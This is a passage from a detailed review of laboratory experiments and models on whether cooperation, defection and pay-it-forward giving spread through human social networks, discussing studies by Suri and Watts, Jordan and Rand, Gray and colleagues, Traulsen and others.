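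The expected effect is below this threshold. If a planted player adds 5 units, as assumed earlier, people next to the paired contributors gave at most about 1 unit more than usual. If Clara has two such neighbours and gives 0.11 units more for each extra unit either of them gives, she gives about 0.2 units more in total. At a rate of 0.2, she gives 0.4 units more. Detecting effects of this size would take between four and twenty times as many games. The two-step estimate of 0.07 from the experiments with strangers implies an increase of 0.7 units for two planted contributors, which is also below the threshold.

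The games are evidence against a strong cascade. Players saw the same neighbours for ten rounds, and if influence had built up over that time, people two steps away could easily have given a unit or two more. Instead they gave slightly less than usual. Repeated contact also apparently did little to strengthen the direct response to a planted contributor, which after many rounds was hardly larger than strangers' response to someone they had met once.

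### Two meanings of distance

Suri and Watts conclude that cooperation did not spread beyond direct neighbours, which appears to contradict Fowler and Christakis. But they call the two sets of results difficult to compare, because Fowler and Christakis's players were reshuffled strangers, connected by a series of meetings rather than by lasting ties. Suri and Watts say that distance between such players is partly the distance between a person's present and past. In their view, Fowler and Christakis mainly found persistence, with people who had been in a generous group continuing to give more for a few rounds.

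This describes the direct effect well but does not explain the effect at two degrees. Clara was never in a group with Anna, so her higher contribution cannot be a lasting response to Anna's. Someone must have passed the influence on, unless the association comes from shared drift within a session. Suri and Watts have a stronger case when they reject the most natural reading of the "three degrees of influence rule", that generosity travels from person to person through a stable network. The data on strangers cannot support that reading because they contain no stable network.

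Players who keep the same neighbours also have reasons to contribute, or not to, that they would not have with strangers. They can give to encourage their neighbours to keep giving, or they can exploit a neighbour who gives everything regardless. The planted contributors never reacted to what others did, so players could exploit them without losing their contributions, which may have weakened the planted contributors' influence.

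Liu and colleagues raise two further objections to the test. First, each person in these networks had several neighbours, so the direct influence of the others could have masked an indirect effect. Second, they say that all the planted players were generous, whereas their own results suggest that selfishness may have more influence. In fact, 17 games had planted free riders, but the 20 games that tested indirect influence had only generous planted players, so they could not show whether free riding reaches people two steps away.

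Other evidence from fixed networks is more favourable to contagion, at least between direct neighbours. In one part of the experiment reported in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), players kept the same neighbours and chose each round whether to cooperate with all of them or none. Defectors were more likely to start cooperating if more of their neighbours had cooperated, and cooperators were more likely to stop if more had defected. Jordan and colleagues suggest that interventions in stable networks such as workplaces could therefore set off cascades. However, they measured only responses to direct neighbours, which Suri and Watts also found.

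### Separate games with each neighbour

In all these networks, Ben makes one contribution that benefits all his neighbours, so he cannot reward Anna without also giving more to Clara. A game that lets him treat the two differently is a harder test of influence.

Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2015), in *Voluntary Cooperation in Local Public Goods Provision*, placed 280 participants in circles of eight. Each participant played one two-person public goods game with the neighbour on the left and another with the neighbour on the right, with 9 units for each game. Contributions in one game did not affect payoffs in the other, and participants saw only what their direct neighbours had done. In three versions of the experiment, each unit contributed paid both players in that game 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 units, with the same rate on both sides. In a fourth, participants received 0.6 on one side and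 0.8 on the other.

People in this mixed version gave 3.5 units on average, compared with 3.0 when both games paid 0.7. They gave about 0.65 units more on the 0.6 side than people whose games both paid 0.6, but only 0.15 units less on the 0.8 side than people whose games both paid 0.8. Angelovski and colleagues conclude that people try to give similar amounts on both sides and tend to settle near the higher one. This tendency could allow Anna's giving to affect Clara's through Ben, even though the games are separate. But the comparison varied the payoffs, not what a neighbour gave, so it does not show that this happens.

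Giving in these circles was also partly strategic. Participants knew that a game would last either 8 or 16 rounds. Contributions dipped in round 8, recovered when the game continued and fell sharply in round 16, when giving could no longer influence later rounds. A fixed neighbour's contributions are therefore both a response to others and an attempt to influence them.

In *Living in Two Neighborhoods*, Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter (2003) made each participant a member of two groups at once, with identical payoffs but different members. They report unambiguous evidence that people give different amounts to the two groups at the same moment, depending on what each group's members give. A participant's general generosity or mood cannot explain this difference. The behavior also limits contagion, because if a participant responds to one group's giving only within that group, the other group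 never sees the response.

A neighbour's defection can make people more cooperative. Hauser et al. (2016) had groups averaging 39 people play a public goods game, and after each round everyone also played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. People cooperated less with neighbours who had given little to the common pot. Low contributors whose neighbours both defected against them then gave more to the pot. Defection worked as a punishment here, whereas a model in which people simply copy their neighbours would predict that they gave less.

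## Cooperation and defection in networks that players can change

In a fixed network, a cooperator whose neighbour free rides must either tolerate it or stop cooperating. Outside the laboratory, she can often end the relationship instead. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, gave players that option. Groups of about 20 people started in a random network with a fifth of all possible links, so each person had about four neighbours. In each round, a player either cooperated with all her neighbours or defected against all of them. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last.

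The researchers assigned groups at random to different types of network. In fixed networks, the links never changed. After each round, the computer picked 10 per cent of all pairs in "viscous" networks and 30 per cent in "fluid" networks. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could then cut the link between them, or create one if there was none, without the other's consent. Cooperation declined in fixed networks, in viscous networks and in networks whose links were reshuffled every round. It held up in fluid networks, where players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators.

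In fluid networks, where players can change their links, people might cooperate because they copy cooperative neighbours, or because they want to keep their links whatever their neighbours do. A higher rate of cooperation in these networks therefore does not show that cooperation is more contagious there.

### Two kinds of switch

Jordan and colleagues, who included all three of the original researchers, reanalysed the data to find out. They split players' choices by what each player had done in the previous round, because a single estimate for all players would have hidden any difference between defectors and cooperators. They then estimated separately how a defector's chance of switching to cooperation and a cooperator's chance of switching to defection depended on the share of neighbours who had cooperated.

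The estimates come from logistic regressions, which model the odds of switching (the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching). Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of these odds as the share of cooperating neighbours goes from none to all. The regressions also control for the round and the number of neighbours.

| Network | Switching to cooperation: coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Switching to defection: coefficient | Odds divided by |
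|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.81 | 2.2 | −2.35 | 10 |
| Viscous | 1.50 | 4.5 | −3.63 | 38 |
| Fluid | 1.48 | 4.4 | −2.55 | 13 |

All six coefficients are statistically significant, so both cooperation and defection were contagious in that people responded to their neighbours. But cooperators responded much more strongly. In fixed networks, a cooperator's odds of switching were about ten times as high if all neighbours had defected as if none had, while a defector's odds were about twice as high if all neighbours had cooperated as if none had. Judging by the published standard errors, chance probably doesn't explain this gap in fixed and viscous networks, but it could explain the smaller gap in fluid ones.

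An effect can look larger when expressed in odds than in probabilities. In round 3 of a fixed network, the equations imply that a defector with four neighbours has a 23 per cent chance of switching to cooperation if no neighbour cooperated and a 40 per cent chance if all did. A cooperator with four neighbours has a 57 per cent chance of switching to defection if no neighbour cooperated and an 11 per cent chance if all did.

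Much of the decline in cooperation in fixed networks seems to come from defectors becoming more reluctant to try cooperation again. Their odds of switching fall by about 18 per cent with every round, whatever their neighbours do, while cooperators' odds hardly change. The stronger response to defection does not by itself make cooperation decline. If half the neighbours cooperated, the same equations give a defector a 31 per cent chance of switching and a cooperator a 29 per cent chance, so the two flows nearly cancel out.

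Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) found the same asymmetry in a larger experiment, reported in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*. Their 1,529 participants played the same game for 15 rounds in 90 networks, with between 0 and 100 per cent of pairs open to change each round. The coefficient was 2.50 for switching to cooperation and −4.94 for switching to defection. An average defector was more likely than not to switch only when more than 86 per cent of neighbours cooperated, and an average cooperator when fewer than 42 per cent did. These figures favour defection more than the earlier ones. With half the neighbours cooperating, a cooperator has a 40 per cent chance of switching and a defector a 29 per cent chance. If everyone's neighbours were representative of the group, cooperation would decline from any level above about one in six.

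### Why cooperators respond more strongly

Jordan and colleagues suggest that cooperators retaliate. People will often pay to get back at someone who has treated them unfairly, and in this game a cooperator can do so by defecting or by cutting the link. Cooperators could defect straight away, but even in fluid networks they could rarely cut a particular link. Each pair had a 30 per cent chance of being picked, and each member then had an even chance of being the one to decide, so a cooperator could cut a given link after only 15 per cent of rounds. Defectors have less reason to retaliate, since they have not given anything.

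Much the same pattern could arise because the two groups contain different kinds of people. In contribution tables, free riders are common, but people who give regardless of others are very rare. Players who have just cooperated are therefore mostly conditional cooperators, while those who have just defected are a mixture of conditional cooperators and committed free riders. Suppose conditional cooperators, whatever they did last, cooperate with a probability of 43 per cent if no neighbour did and 89 per cent if all did, as estimated for cooperators in fixed networks. If half the defectors follow this rule and the other half never cooperate, the share of defectors who switch to cooperation rises from about 22 per cent when no neighbour cooperated to 45 per cent when all did, not far from the estimated 23 and 40. The asymmetry may therefore be weak evidence of how strongly any one person responds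 to good and bad examples.

Other evidence also suggests that defectors differ in how ready they are to switch. In *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, Zhu (2026) reanalysed a changing-network experiment with 1,462 participants. Among defectors, taking 2.7 times as long over a decision was associated with 44 per cent higher odds of cooperating in the next round, with the number and share of cooperating neighbours held constant. Cooperators who took longer were more likely to defect. Zhu interprets slow decisions as a sign of inner conflict. Fast defectors were also more willing than slow ones to accept links, as one would expect of people comfortable with free riding.

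### Cooperating early to attract partners

Jordan and colleagues had predicted that people in fluid networks would respond less to their neighbours, because cooperating could also attract new partners. A defector surrounded by defectors gains nothing from them by switching to cooperation, but may attract cooperators from elsewhere. This incentive should weaken once new links become rare, which happened around round five.

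The estimates for switching to cooperation fit this prediction. In fluid networks, the coefficient on neighbours' cooperation was 1.02 before round five (p = 0.30) and 2.70 from then on (p < 0.0001). It did not change significantly over time in fixed or viscous networks, so players' growing familiarity with the game is unlikely to explain the increase in fluid networks. The table shows the probabilities that the equations imply for a defector with four neighbours.

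| Network and round | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, round 2 | 25% | 48% |
| Fixed, round 6 | 14% | 25% |
| Fluid, round 2 | 31% | 40% |
| Fluid, round 6 | 9% | 41% |

In fluid networks, defectors with cooperative neighbours were about as likely to switch to cooperation in round 6 as in round 2. By round 6, defectors whose neighbours also defected had largely stopped switching. If they had switched earlier to find better partners, they should stop once new partners became scarce.

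In a second test, on individual players, the more new neighbours a defector had gained after the previous round, the less the decision to switch to cooperating depended on what the neighbours had done (interaction −0.59, p = 0.02). Losing neighbours had no such effect. Jordan and colleagues interpret new links as a sign to the player that more partners are available. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), the original experiment also found that defectors became twice as willing to cooperate after others had excluded them, which again suggests that people cooperate to gain partners.

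The evidence that contagion in fluid networks was weaker early on is thin. The early coefficient of 1.02 is slightly higher than the 0.81 for fixed networks over the whole game, and it is so uncertain that it fits anything from no contagion to very strong contagion. There is clearer evidence that contagion in fluid networks grew over time. From about round four, the estimates in fluid networks exceed those for the other networks, and a return to fixed-network conditions alone cannot explain that.

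Defection was contagious from the start in all three types of network. Jordan and colleagues had expected the wish for new partners to protect cooperators too, since a cooperator could keep cooperating and wait for a chance to cut the link to a defector, but many defected instead. The researchers conclude that in a fluid network it may be more useful to keep cooperators from defecting than to expose defectors to cooperators.

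### Visible payoffs

Three earlier experiments on fixed networks had found that only defection was contagious. Jordan and colleagues conjecture that their results differed because participants saw different information. In the earlier experiments, players learned their neighbours' payoffs as well as their choices, and defectors usually earned more. A defector inclined to follow cooperative neighbours would have been reminded that those neighbours were earning less. In the data that Jordan and colleagues used, players saw only their neighbours' choices and their own payoff.

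The results of Shirado and colleagues are consistent with the conjecture, because cooperation was again contagious among participants who did not see their neighbours' payoffs. But neither experiment varied what players saw, and Jordan and colleagues note that the earlier games also had different payoffs. A proper test would vary only whether players see their neighbours' payoffs. The experiment in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* did vary this information, and showing neighbours' payoffs made people more likely to imitate defection when the payoff differences were large.

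Visible payoffs might explain why cooperation failed to spread in the earlier experiments, but they cannot explain why defection had the larger effect in the data of Jordan and colleagues, because payoffs were not visible in that study.

### Neighbours whom nobody assigned

The experimenters assigned the type of network at random, so they can attribute differences in cooperation between the types to the rules for changing links. They did not assign neighbours' behaviour, so a neighbour who cooperates in round 4 may be responding to what the player did in rounds 1 to 3.

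Suppose Ben usually cooperates but defects once. His neighbours are used to his cooperation and mostly still cooperate, and in the next round he cooperates again. Dora has defected from the start, so her neighbours have stopped cooperating, and she defects again. In the regression, Ben and Dora both count as players who defected in the last round, and only the one with cooperative neighbours switched to cooperation. This difference can arise even if the neighbours influenced neither player.

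Fluid networks make this problem worse because players choose whom to keep. Cooperators leave Dora and stay with Ben, so after several rounds a player's neighbours increasingly reflect that player's own past. This could make contagion appear to grow only in fluid networks, a pattern that Jordan and colleagues attribute to the search for partners. Their analysis follows behaviour from one round to the next, which establishes the order of events, but it controls only for the player's latest choice, not earlier ones.

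### Whether players leave defectors

Cooperators who can change their links often do not do so to get away from defectors, which should be the most helpful use of that ability if defection spreads through contact. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) had groups of 24 play a prisoner's dilemma for 12 rounds and choose whom to link to, with new links requiring both players' consent. When players could change partners at least every three rounds, cooperation mostly stayed between 80 and 100 per cent until it collapsed near the end. Yet cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of defectors' link proposals and rarely cut links with defectors. When a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators defected too, which Wang and colleagues call a "defection cascade".

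The payoffs gave cooperators little reason to cut links with defectors. A cooperator lost one point from a link with a defector but earned four from a new link with another cooperator, so using a move to add a cooperator was better than using it to drop a defector. Wang and colleagues then raised the loss from meeting a defector to five points and made two linked defectors lose a point each. The share of link changes that were cuts rose from 10 to 22 per cent, and cooperation came close to 100 per cent and lasted longer.

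Studies disagree on how often links must change to support cooperation. Rand and colleagues found no significant benefit when 10 per cent of pairs could change, which fits theories in which cooperation needs a minimum rate of change. Wang and colleagues found large benefits from one change every three rounds and no sign of a threshold. Shirado and colleagues found that cooperation declined even at 30 per cent and held up best at 70 per cent. At low rates, players formed links indiscriminately and cooperators ended up with many defecting neighbours. At 100 per cent, defectors formed links with cooperators faster than cooperators could break them. They could do this because new links needed no consent, unlike in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

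*Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) reports a laboratory test in which cooperation depended more on whether participants could easily work out the consequences of defecting than on whether the network's structure limited the spread of a breakdown in cooperation. Some theorists expect more cooperation in networks that limit this spread, but in the test this was not a main determinant.

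### Changing neighbours by experiment

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, intervened in the networks. Groups of 16 people played a similar game for 30 rounds, with 5 per cent of pairs open to change each round. In most versions, every person had one computer-controlled neighbour, or bot. Some bots only played the game, while others also offered their human neighbour a chance to make or cut a link with another person. Eight groups played each version.

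| Version | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offers to make or cut a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offers to link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offers to cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated but made no offers did not noticeably slow the decline in cooperation. This is weak evidence against the contagion of cooperation, because one bot among about five neighbours has little effect on the share who cooperate. If half of a player's human neighbours cooperate, adding the bot raises the share only from 50 to about 59 per cent.

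Introducing people to cooperators did not help, perhaps because meeting a defector sways a cooperator more than meeting a cooperator sways a defector. Suppose a defector and a cooperator each have four neighbours, two of whom cooperate, and a bot links them. By the estimates of Shirado and colleagues, the defector's chance of switching to cooperation rises from about 29 to 34 per cent, while the cooperator's chance of switching to defection rises from about 40 to 52 per cent. The new link also makes cooperating more expensive for both, and Shirado and Christakis found that people with more neighbours cooperated less. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from contagion.

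Links between cooperators and defectors may still be useful at the right time. Zhu describes a system by McKee and colleagues that learned to rearrange links and raised cooperation. It tended to bring defectors and cooperators together in early rounds and separate them later. Shirado and Christakis also tried a single bot with five links, which dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. It offered these cooperators the option to break any link with a defector, and introduced them to other cooperators only when all their neighbours were already cooperating. Cooperation improved compared with groups without bots, and in later rounds more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions.

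## Chains of giving to a third person

In a public goods game, Anna's contribution benefits Ben and also shows him how others behave. Tsvetkova and Macy (2014) point out in *The Social Contagion of Generosity* that he could be responding to either. Experiments can separate the two by studying pay-it-forward reciprocity, in which someone who has been helped then helps a third person. Theorists also call this upstream or generalized reciprocity. In these experiments, Ben receives something from Anna, whom he cannot repay, and then decides how much to give Clara. If the experimenter randomly determines what Ben receives, any effect on what Clara gets must come through Ben's decision.

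### Passing on greed and generosity

For *Paying It Forward*, Gray, Ward and Norton (2014) recruited 100 people at subway stations and tourist spots. Most of them opened an envelope containing nothing, $3 or $6, supposedly their share of $6 that an earlier participant had split. They then split another $6 between themselves and a stranger who would come later. A control group only did the second step.

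The published differences imply that people left the stranger $1.36 after receiving nothing, about $3.40 after receiving $3, and $3.71 after receiving $6. The control group gave more than people who had received nothing and less than those who had received $3 or $6. People who received the whole $6 did not give detectably more than those who received an equal split (p = 0.55).

Gray and colleagues conclude that people pass on greed more than generosity. Part of their evidence is that people gave amounts closer to what they had received after greed than after generosity. But this measure is biased towards greed even if people ignore how others have treated them. Someone who always gives $2 is $2 away from a greedy split and $4 away from a generous one. Comparisons with control groups are better evidence. In a later experiment, 96 people divided pleasant and tedious tasks instead of money.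 Those who had received only tedious tasks left fewer pleasant ones for the next person than the control group did. The number left by those who had received an equal or generous share did not differ significantly from the control group's.

People who received $6 also had more money, which could have made them more generous. As a check, another 100 people first won $6 or nothing on the roll of a die. Winning $6 raised giving about half as much as receiving it from a person did, and this smaller effect could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

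Bad mood also seems to matter. In an experiment with 165 online workers, people who received a greedy split and then looked at abstract art left a third person an average of 0.37 out of two pleasant tasks. Those who read cartoons instead left 0.78, about the same as people who had received a generous split, so the cartoons apparently removed the effect of the greedy split.

Later evidence is less favourable. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Paying it forward*, a student project from a collection published in 2023, and rates it as failed. Rudzińska-Wojciechowska, Wojciechowski and Sekścińska (2025), in *Reciprocity and Generalized Reciprocity*, ran a much larger experiment with 680 people, all of whom first received an unfair offer. Participants gave less to the person responsible than to an uninvolved stranger. The experiment had no fairly treated group, so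 it cannot show whether strangers received less than they otherwise would have. The paper also describes a 2022 study by Wendelin Schnedler in which unfairly treated people felt worse but did not give significantly less to third parties.

### How quickly a chain fades

Suppose each person passes on a fraction q of any extra amount received. If Anna gives Ben one unit more, he gives Clara q more, she gives the next person q² more, and so on. Beyond the first gift, the whole chain adds

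q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q).

The first experiment by Gray and colleagues implies q = (3.71 − 1.36) / 6, or about 0.39. Their experiment with the die implies about 0.20, and their experiments with tasks give similar values. Liu and colleagues found 0.24 per token in their chains of public goods games. The table shows what happens if Anna gives Ben $6 instead of nothing.

| q | Extra from Ben | Extra from Clara | Extra from the next person | Whole chain after Anna |
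|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | $2.34 | $0.91 | $0.36 | $3.84 |
| 0.20 | $1.20 | $0.24 | $0.05 | $1.50 |

The chain adds 64 per cent of the first gift in one case and 25 per cent in the other, mostly from Ben. The total was much larger in the public goods cascade because each player influenced three others at once.

A single q is accurate only if people respond in proportion to what they receive, and the first experiment suggests that they do not. Raising Ben's share from nothing to $3 increased his giving by about $2, while raising it from $3 to $6 added only about 30 cents. If giving changes linearly between these amounts, a chain that starts with nothing continues with gifts of about $1.40, $2.30, $2.90 and $3.30. In a chain that starts with $6, Ben's gift is already close to an equal split. The effect of greed would then extend further along the chain than the effect of generosity, but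 it too would largely disappear within four people.

### Receiving help and seeing it

Tsvetkova and Macy ran an experiment in which players received the same amount of money whether or not another participant had helped them. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk into groups of 150, in which only people with an invitation could play. Each player earned $1 or $2 plus a $1 bonus, and could give up the bonus to create an invitation for a random member of the group. The experimenters sent the first invitations. Later players read the same instructions as the first players, except for one added sentence explaining that another participant had given up a bonus to invite them.

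The analysis covers 1,070 decisions by 518 people, who gave up the bonus 68 per cent of the time. Among players who could not see what others had done, those invited by another participant had about seven times the odds of giving (p = 0.030). But the share who gave rose only slightly. Of the 327 people who played more than once, only 47 changed their decision, and someone who is already 99 per cent certain to give can hardly become more likely to do so. The effect also appeared only in comparisons of the same person's decisions over time. In these comparisons, the invitation from the experimenters always came before the one from a participant, because the reverse order was not possible. The statistical model adjusts for earlier games and waiting time, but these may not capture everything that changed between decisions.

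Other players saw a list of the donations made so far. Among those invited by the experimenters, seeing up to 75 donations raised the odds of giving about elevenfold (p = 0.043) compared with seeing no list. Those who saw more than 75 were not significantly more generous than people without a list. It is uncertain whether giving declines as the list grows, because the drop beyond 150 donations is significant in one analysis (p = 0.022) but not in another (p = 0.198).

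Players who had received help showed no such decline, and the difference between the two groups was significant. Tsvetkova and Macy suggest that people who see a lot of giving conclude that their own contribution isn't needed, unless they feel obliged to pass on a favour. Observation could start many more chains than receiving help does, because thousands of people can see a favour that only one person receives. But if this interpretation is right, the effect of observation would weaken once helping becomes common.

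### Repeated decisions

In most of these experiments, people decided once or a few times. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) had 131 Japanese students make up to 45 decisions each, in groups of 17 or 19. A student received 10 yen, about 8 US cents, and either kept it or gave it to the next person, who then received 20 yen. Before deciding, the student learned whether the previous person had given or kept the money. Everyone's displayed name changed after each decision, so nobody could recognise a benefactor.

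Receiving a gift increased students' giving only in their first two decisions. Over the whole game, they gave 42 per cent of the time whether or not they had received a gift, so q was zero. Cooperation came from students already inclined to give. Those whom a questionnaire had classed as prosocial one or two months earlier had 7.5 times the odds of giving.

Unconditional givers can produce what looks like a chain. If every student gives with a probability of 42 per cent regardless of what came before, unbroken runs of giving average 1.7 in length, and the actual runs fitted this pattern. Unconditional giving could also explain chains reported in newspapers. In 2012, 228 customers in a row took part in a chain of paying for the next person's order at a drive-through in Winnipeg. This shows that nearly all of them were willing to pay, but not how many would have paid if nobody had paid for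 them.

In another game, the same students learned whether the person they could give to had given to someone else. They gave 71 per cent of the time if that person had given and 47 per cent if not, and this difference lasted throughout the game. Giving could earn them a reputation and later gifts, so they had a selfish reason to keep giving.

Horita and colleagues note that earlier experiments found lasting pay-it-forward reciprocity when three or four people gave to each other in a fixed circle. A favour can easily return to its giver in such a small circle.

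### Why the favour rarely comes back

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled circles of this kind in 1989. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, restates their model. Each of N players can pay a cost c to give the next player a larger benefit b. After every step, the game continues with probability δ. A player who passes on a gift pays c immediately, and the gift needs N − 1 more steps to come back to her. Passing it on is worthwhile only if

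δ^(N−1) × b > c.

A defector saves the cost at every step and keeps receiving gifts until those already on their way to her run out. With two players, the formula describes direct reciprocity, in which Ben repays Anna. With b = 2c, as in the game the Japanese students played, and δ = 0.9, cooperation is stable in a circle of up to seven players. A circle of 19 would need a δ above 0.96.

Masuda notes that δ can also stand for the probability that a willing player passes on a gift. Laboratory values are far below what is needed. In a circle of three, the return on a gift depends on two other people passing it on. With q = 0.39, only 0.39², or 15 per cent, of the effect comes back, so the benefit would have to be 6.6 times the cost. With q = 0.20, it would have to be 25 times the cost.

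Friends of friends are often friends, so real networks contain many triangles. Masuda tested whether these triangles help cooperation and found that they barely do, in networks of 20 and of 200 players. A player in a network divides what she passes on among all her neighbours, so only a small part of it returns to her through any one triangle. If one player found it profitable to defect, others followed until nobody cooperated.

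In a large population without any network, the favour does not return to the giver. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, assume that a fraction h of those who pay forward are grateful at any moment and help whomever they meet. If x is the share of the population who pay forward, everyone, including defectors, receives an average benefit of x × h × b. Those who pay forward also bear an average cost of h × c, so they earn that much less than defectors however common they are, and they die out except for the few that mutation keeps adding.

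A second group of helpers can reverse this result if they help only people with a good reputation. Let y be their share of the population and g the share of those paying forward who have a good reputation. Paying forward then earns more than defecting if

y × g × b > h × c.

If g and h are equal and the benefit is three times the cost, more than a third of the population must help on the basis of reputation. Those who pay forward survive because their giving earns them a good reputation. In simulations on networks, Dubey and Chakraborty found that those who pay forward sometimes coexist with the reputation-based helpers and sometimes lose out to them, depending on how experiences and reputations are updated.

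Other mechanisms can also make up for the missing return. According to Horita and colleagues, Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch showed in 2007 that pay-it-forward cooperation is stable when combined with direct reciprocity or a spatial network. Chiang and Takahashi (2011), in *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, found that linking players mostly to others with the same trait helps, because fewer gifts then go to defectors. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), several forms of reciprocity compete, and direct reciprocity is the one that sustains cooperation when players explore new strategies. Masuda mentions one exception to the general result, a 2011 model by Zoltan Barta and colleagues in which paying forward evolves on its own.

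### Gratitude beyond lasting relationships

People can pass favours on to a third person in the laboratory even if this behaviour would never have evolved by itself. It disappears when a model includes it as a strategy in a large mixed population and lets players copy whatever earns more. Making it a fixed response of every player assumes what an evolutionary model has to explain.

Passing help on to a third person may be a by-product of returning favours. Gratitude makes people repay those who help them, which benefits them in a lasting relationship, and the feeling may persist when they cannot repay the benefactor. Alternatively, people may have learned to return favours among friends and colleagues, and carry the habit into the laboratory. Capuchin monkeys and four-year-old children also pass on good and bad treatment, according to *Give What You Get*, so the behaviour probably does not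 depend on an elaborate social norm. Both explanations fit the fading after two decisions, since emotions pass and people can unlearn a habit that does not benefit them.

Even if helping strangers is a by-product of gratitude towards lasting partners, the overall habit must bring a net gain. Suppose a share r of encounters are with a lasting partner who returns a favour with probability δ, and the rest are with strangers who never do. Helping everyone after being helped brings a net gain if r × δ × b > c. With b = 3c and δ = 0.9, at least 37 per cent of encounters must be with lasting partners. But people who help only their lasting partners do better. If half of all encounters are with such partners, they gain an average of 0.85c per encounter, compared with 0.35c for those who help everyone. The by-product explanation therefore needs a reason why people do not confine their gratitude to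 lasting partners, such as the difficulty of knowing whom they will meet again.

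## Measuring how strongly payoffs guide people's choices

Paying forward dies out in a model because the players copy whatever earns more. Traulsen and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how far people do the same. They estimated β, the intensity of selection, and the exploration rate, measured as how often players switched strategies when they had no one to copy.

### Sixteen players on a grid

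In 2003 and 2004, 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. The researchers placed each group on a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a player either cooperated with all four or defected against all four. As described earlier, two cooperators earned €0.30 each per game, and defecting always earned a player €0.10 more than cooperating. After every round, players saw their own total payoff and their neighbours' choices and total payoffs. The players did not know how many rounds there would be.

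In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other 10, players knew that everyone moved to a new random position after each round. Cooperation began at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with reshuffled ones, then fell in much the same way. The two versions differed significantly only in round 4, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of rounds tested.

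With the same neighbours, a defector earned 40 cents more per round than a cooperator. A cooperator could earn more than a defector only by having at least two more cooperating neighbours.

### How often people copied the best neighbour

Traulsen and colleagues analysed the 5,760 decisions that players with fixed neighbours made after seeing a result. They first tested the rule "imitate the best", under which players copy the neighbour who earned most, unless they earned more themselves. At the start, 62 per cent of decisions fitted this rule. The share that didn't fit fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round, which leaves about 15 per cent at the end.

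A decision can also fit the rule by chance, since someone who picks at random between two options will make the predicted choice half the time. If 38 per cent of decisions contradict the rule because they are random, another 38 per cent match it by accident, and only 24 per cent are real imitation. The same calculation puts imitation at about 70 per cent by the end of the game. Simulated players who followed this mixture of random choice and imitation reproduced the decline in cooperation.

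Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data from all 25 groups. They point out that a defector was almost always the top earner in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to imitate the best. To see how much imitation would appear by chance, they kept each player's choices but shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times. Real choices matched the best neighbour's about 75 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant increase over the shuffled data. The same test showed no statistically significant difference in a larger lattice experiment, reported by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*.

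The rise from 24 to 70 per cent is poor evidence that people imitated more as the game went on, because they may just have learned to defect.

### Switching with no one to copy

When a player and all four neighbours had made the same choice, cooperators switched to defection with a probability of 0.28 ± 0.07, and defectors switched to cooperation with a probability of 0.25 ± 0.01. Both probabilities are well above the 0.10 that theorists had considered high.

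The estimate for cooperators comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors, and most of the 45 are probably from round 1. If 70 per cent of players cooperate in that round, independently of each other, the probability that a player and all four neighbours cooperate is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, which gives about 40 cases among 240 players. The defectors' cases must come mostly from later rounds, when cooperation had become rarer. Grujić and colleagues found that exploration declined during the game, so the similarity of the two estimates may be a coincidence.

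Modellers who borrow these numbers also have to check what exploration means in their model. If exploring players pick at random from both strategies, half of them keep the one they had, so the model needs an exploration rate of 0.5 to produce a switching probability of 0.25.

### Fitting a curve to payoff differences

In the other 4,315 decisions, at least one neighbour had chosen differently from the player. For each of these, Traulsen and colleagues subtracted the player's payoff from that of the best-paid neighbour who had chosen differently. They fitted the pairwise comparison rule to these differences and obtained β = 1.20 ± 0.25. When they instead used the average payoff of the neighbours who had chosen differently, the estimate was 1.15 ± 0.23.

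These values are per euro. The players' screens showed payoffs in units of ten cents, so €0.60 appeared as 6, and in those units β is 0.12. If β were 1.20 per ten cents, players would almost never have copied someone who had earned a euro less, which does not fit the data. With β = 1.20 per euro, a player switches with a probability of 0.53 if the neighbour earned €0.10 more and 0.77 if the neighbour earned €1.00 more.

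Defectors were generally more reluctant to change than cooperators, and this reluctance appears in the single curve as an effect of payoffs. The two are mixed because a cooperator's payoff gap on this grid could lie anywhere between −€0.20 and €1.60, and a defector's between −€1.60 and €0.20. Nearly all the information about large positive gaps therefore comes from cooperators, and about large negative gaps from defectors. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each group and let its height vary as well as its slope, β fell to 0.67 ± 0.28 for cooperators and 0.99 ± 0.23 for defectors.

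| Player, and what the neighbour earned | Single curve | Separate curves | Combined formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
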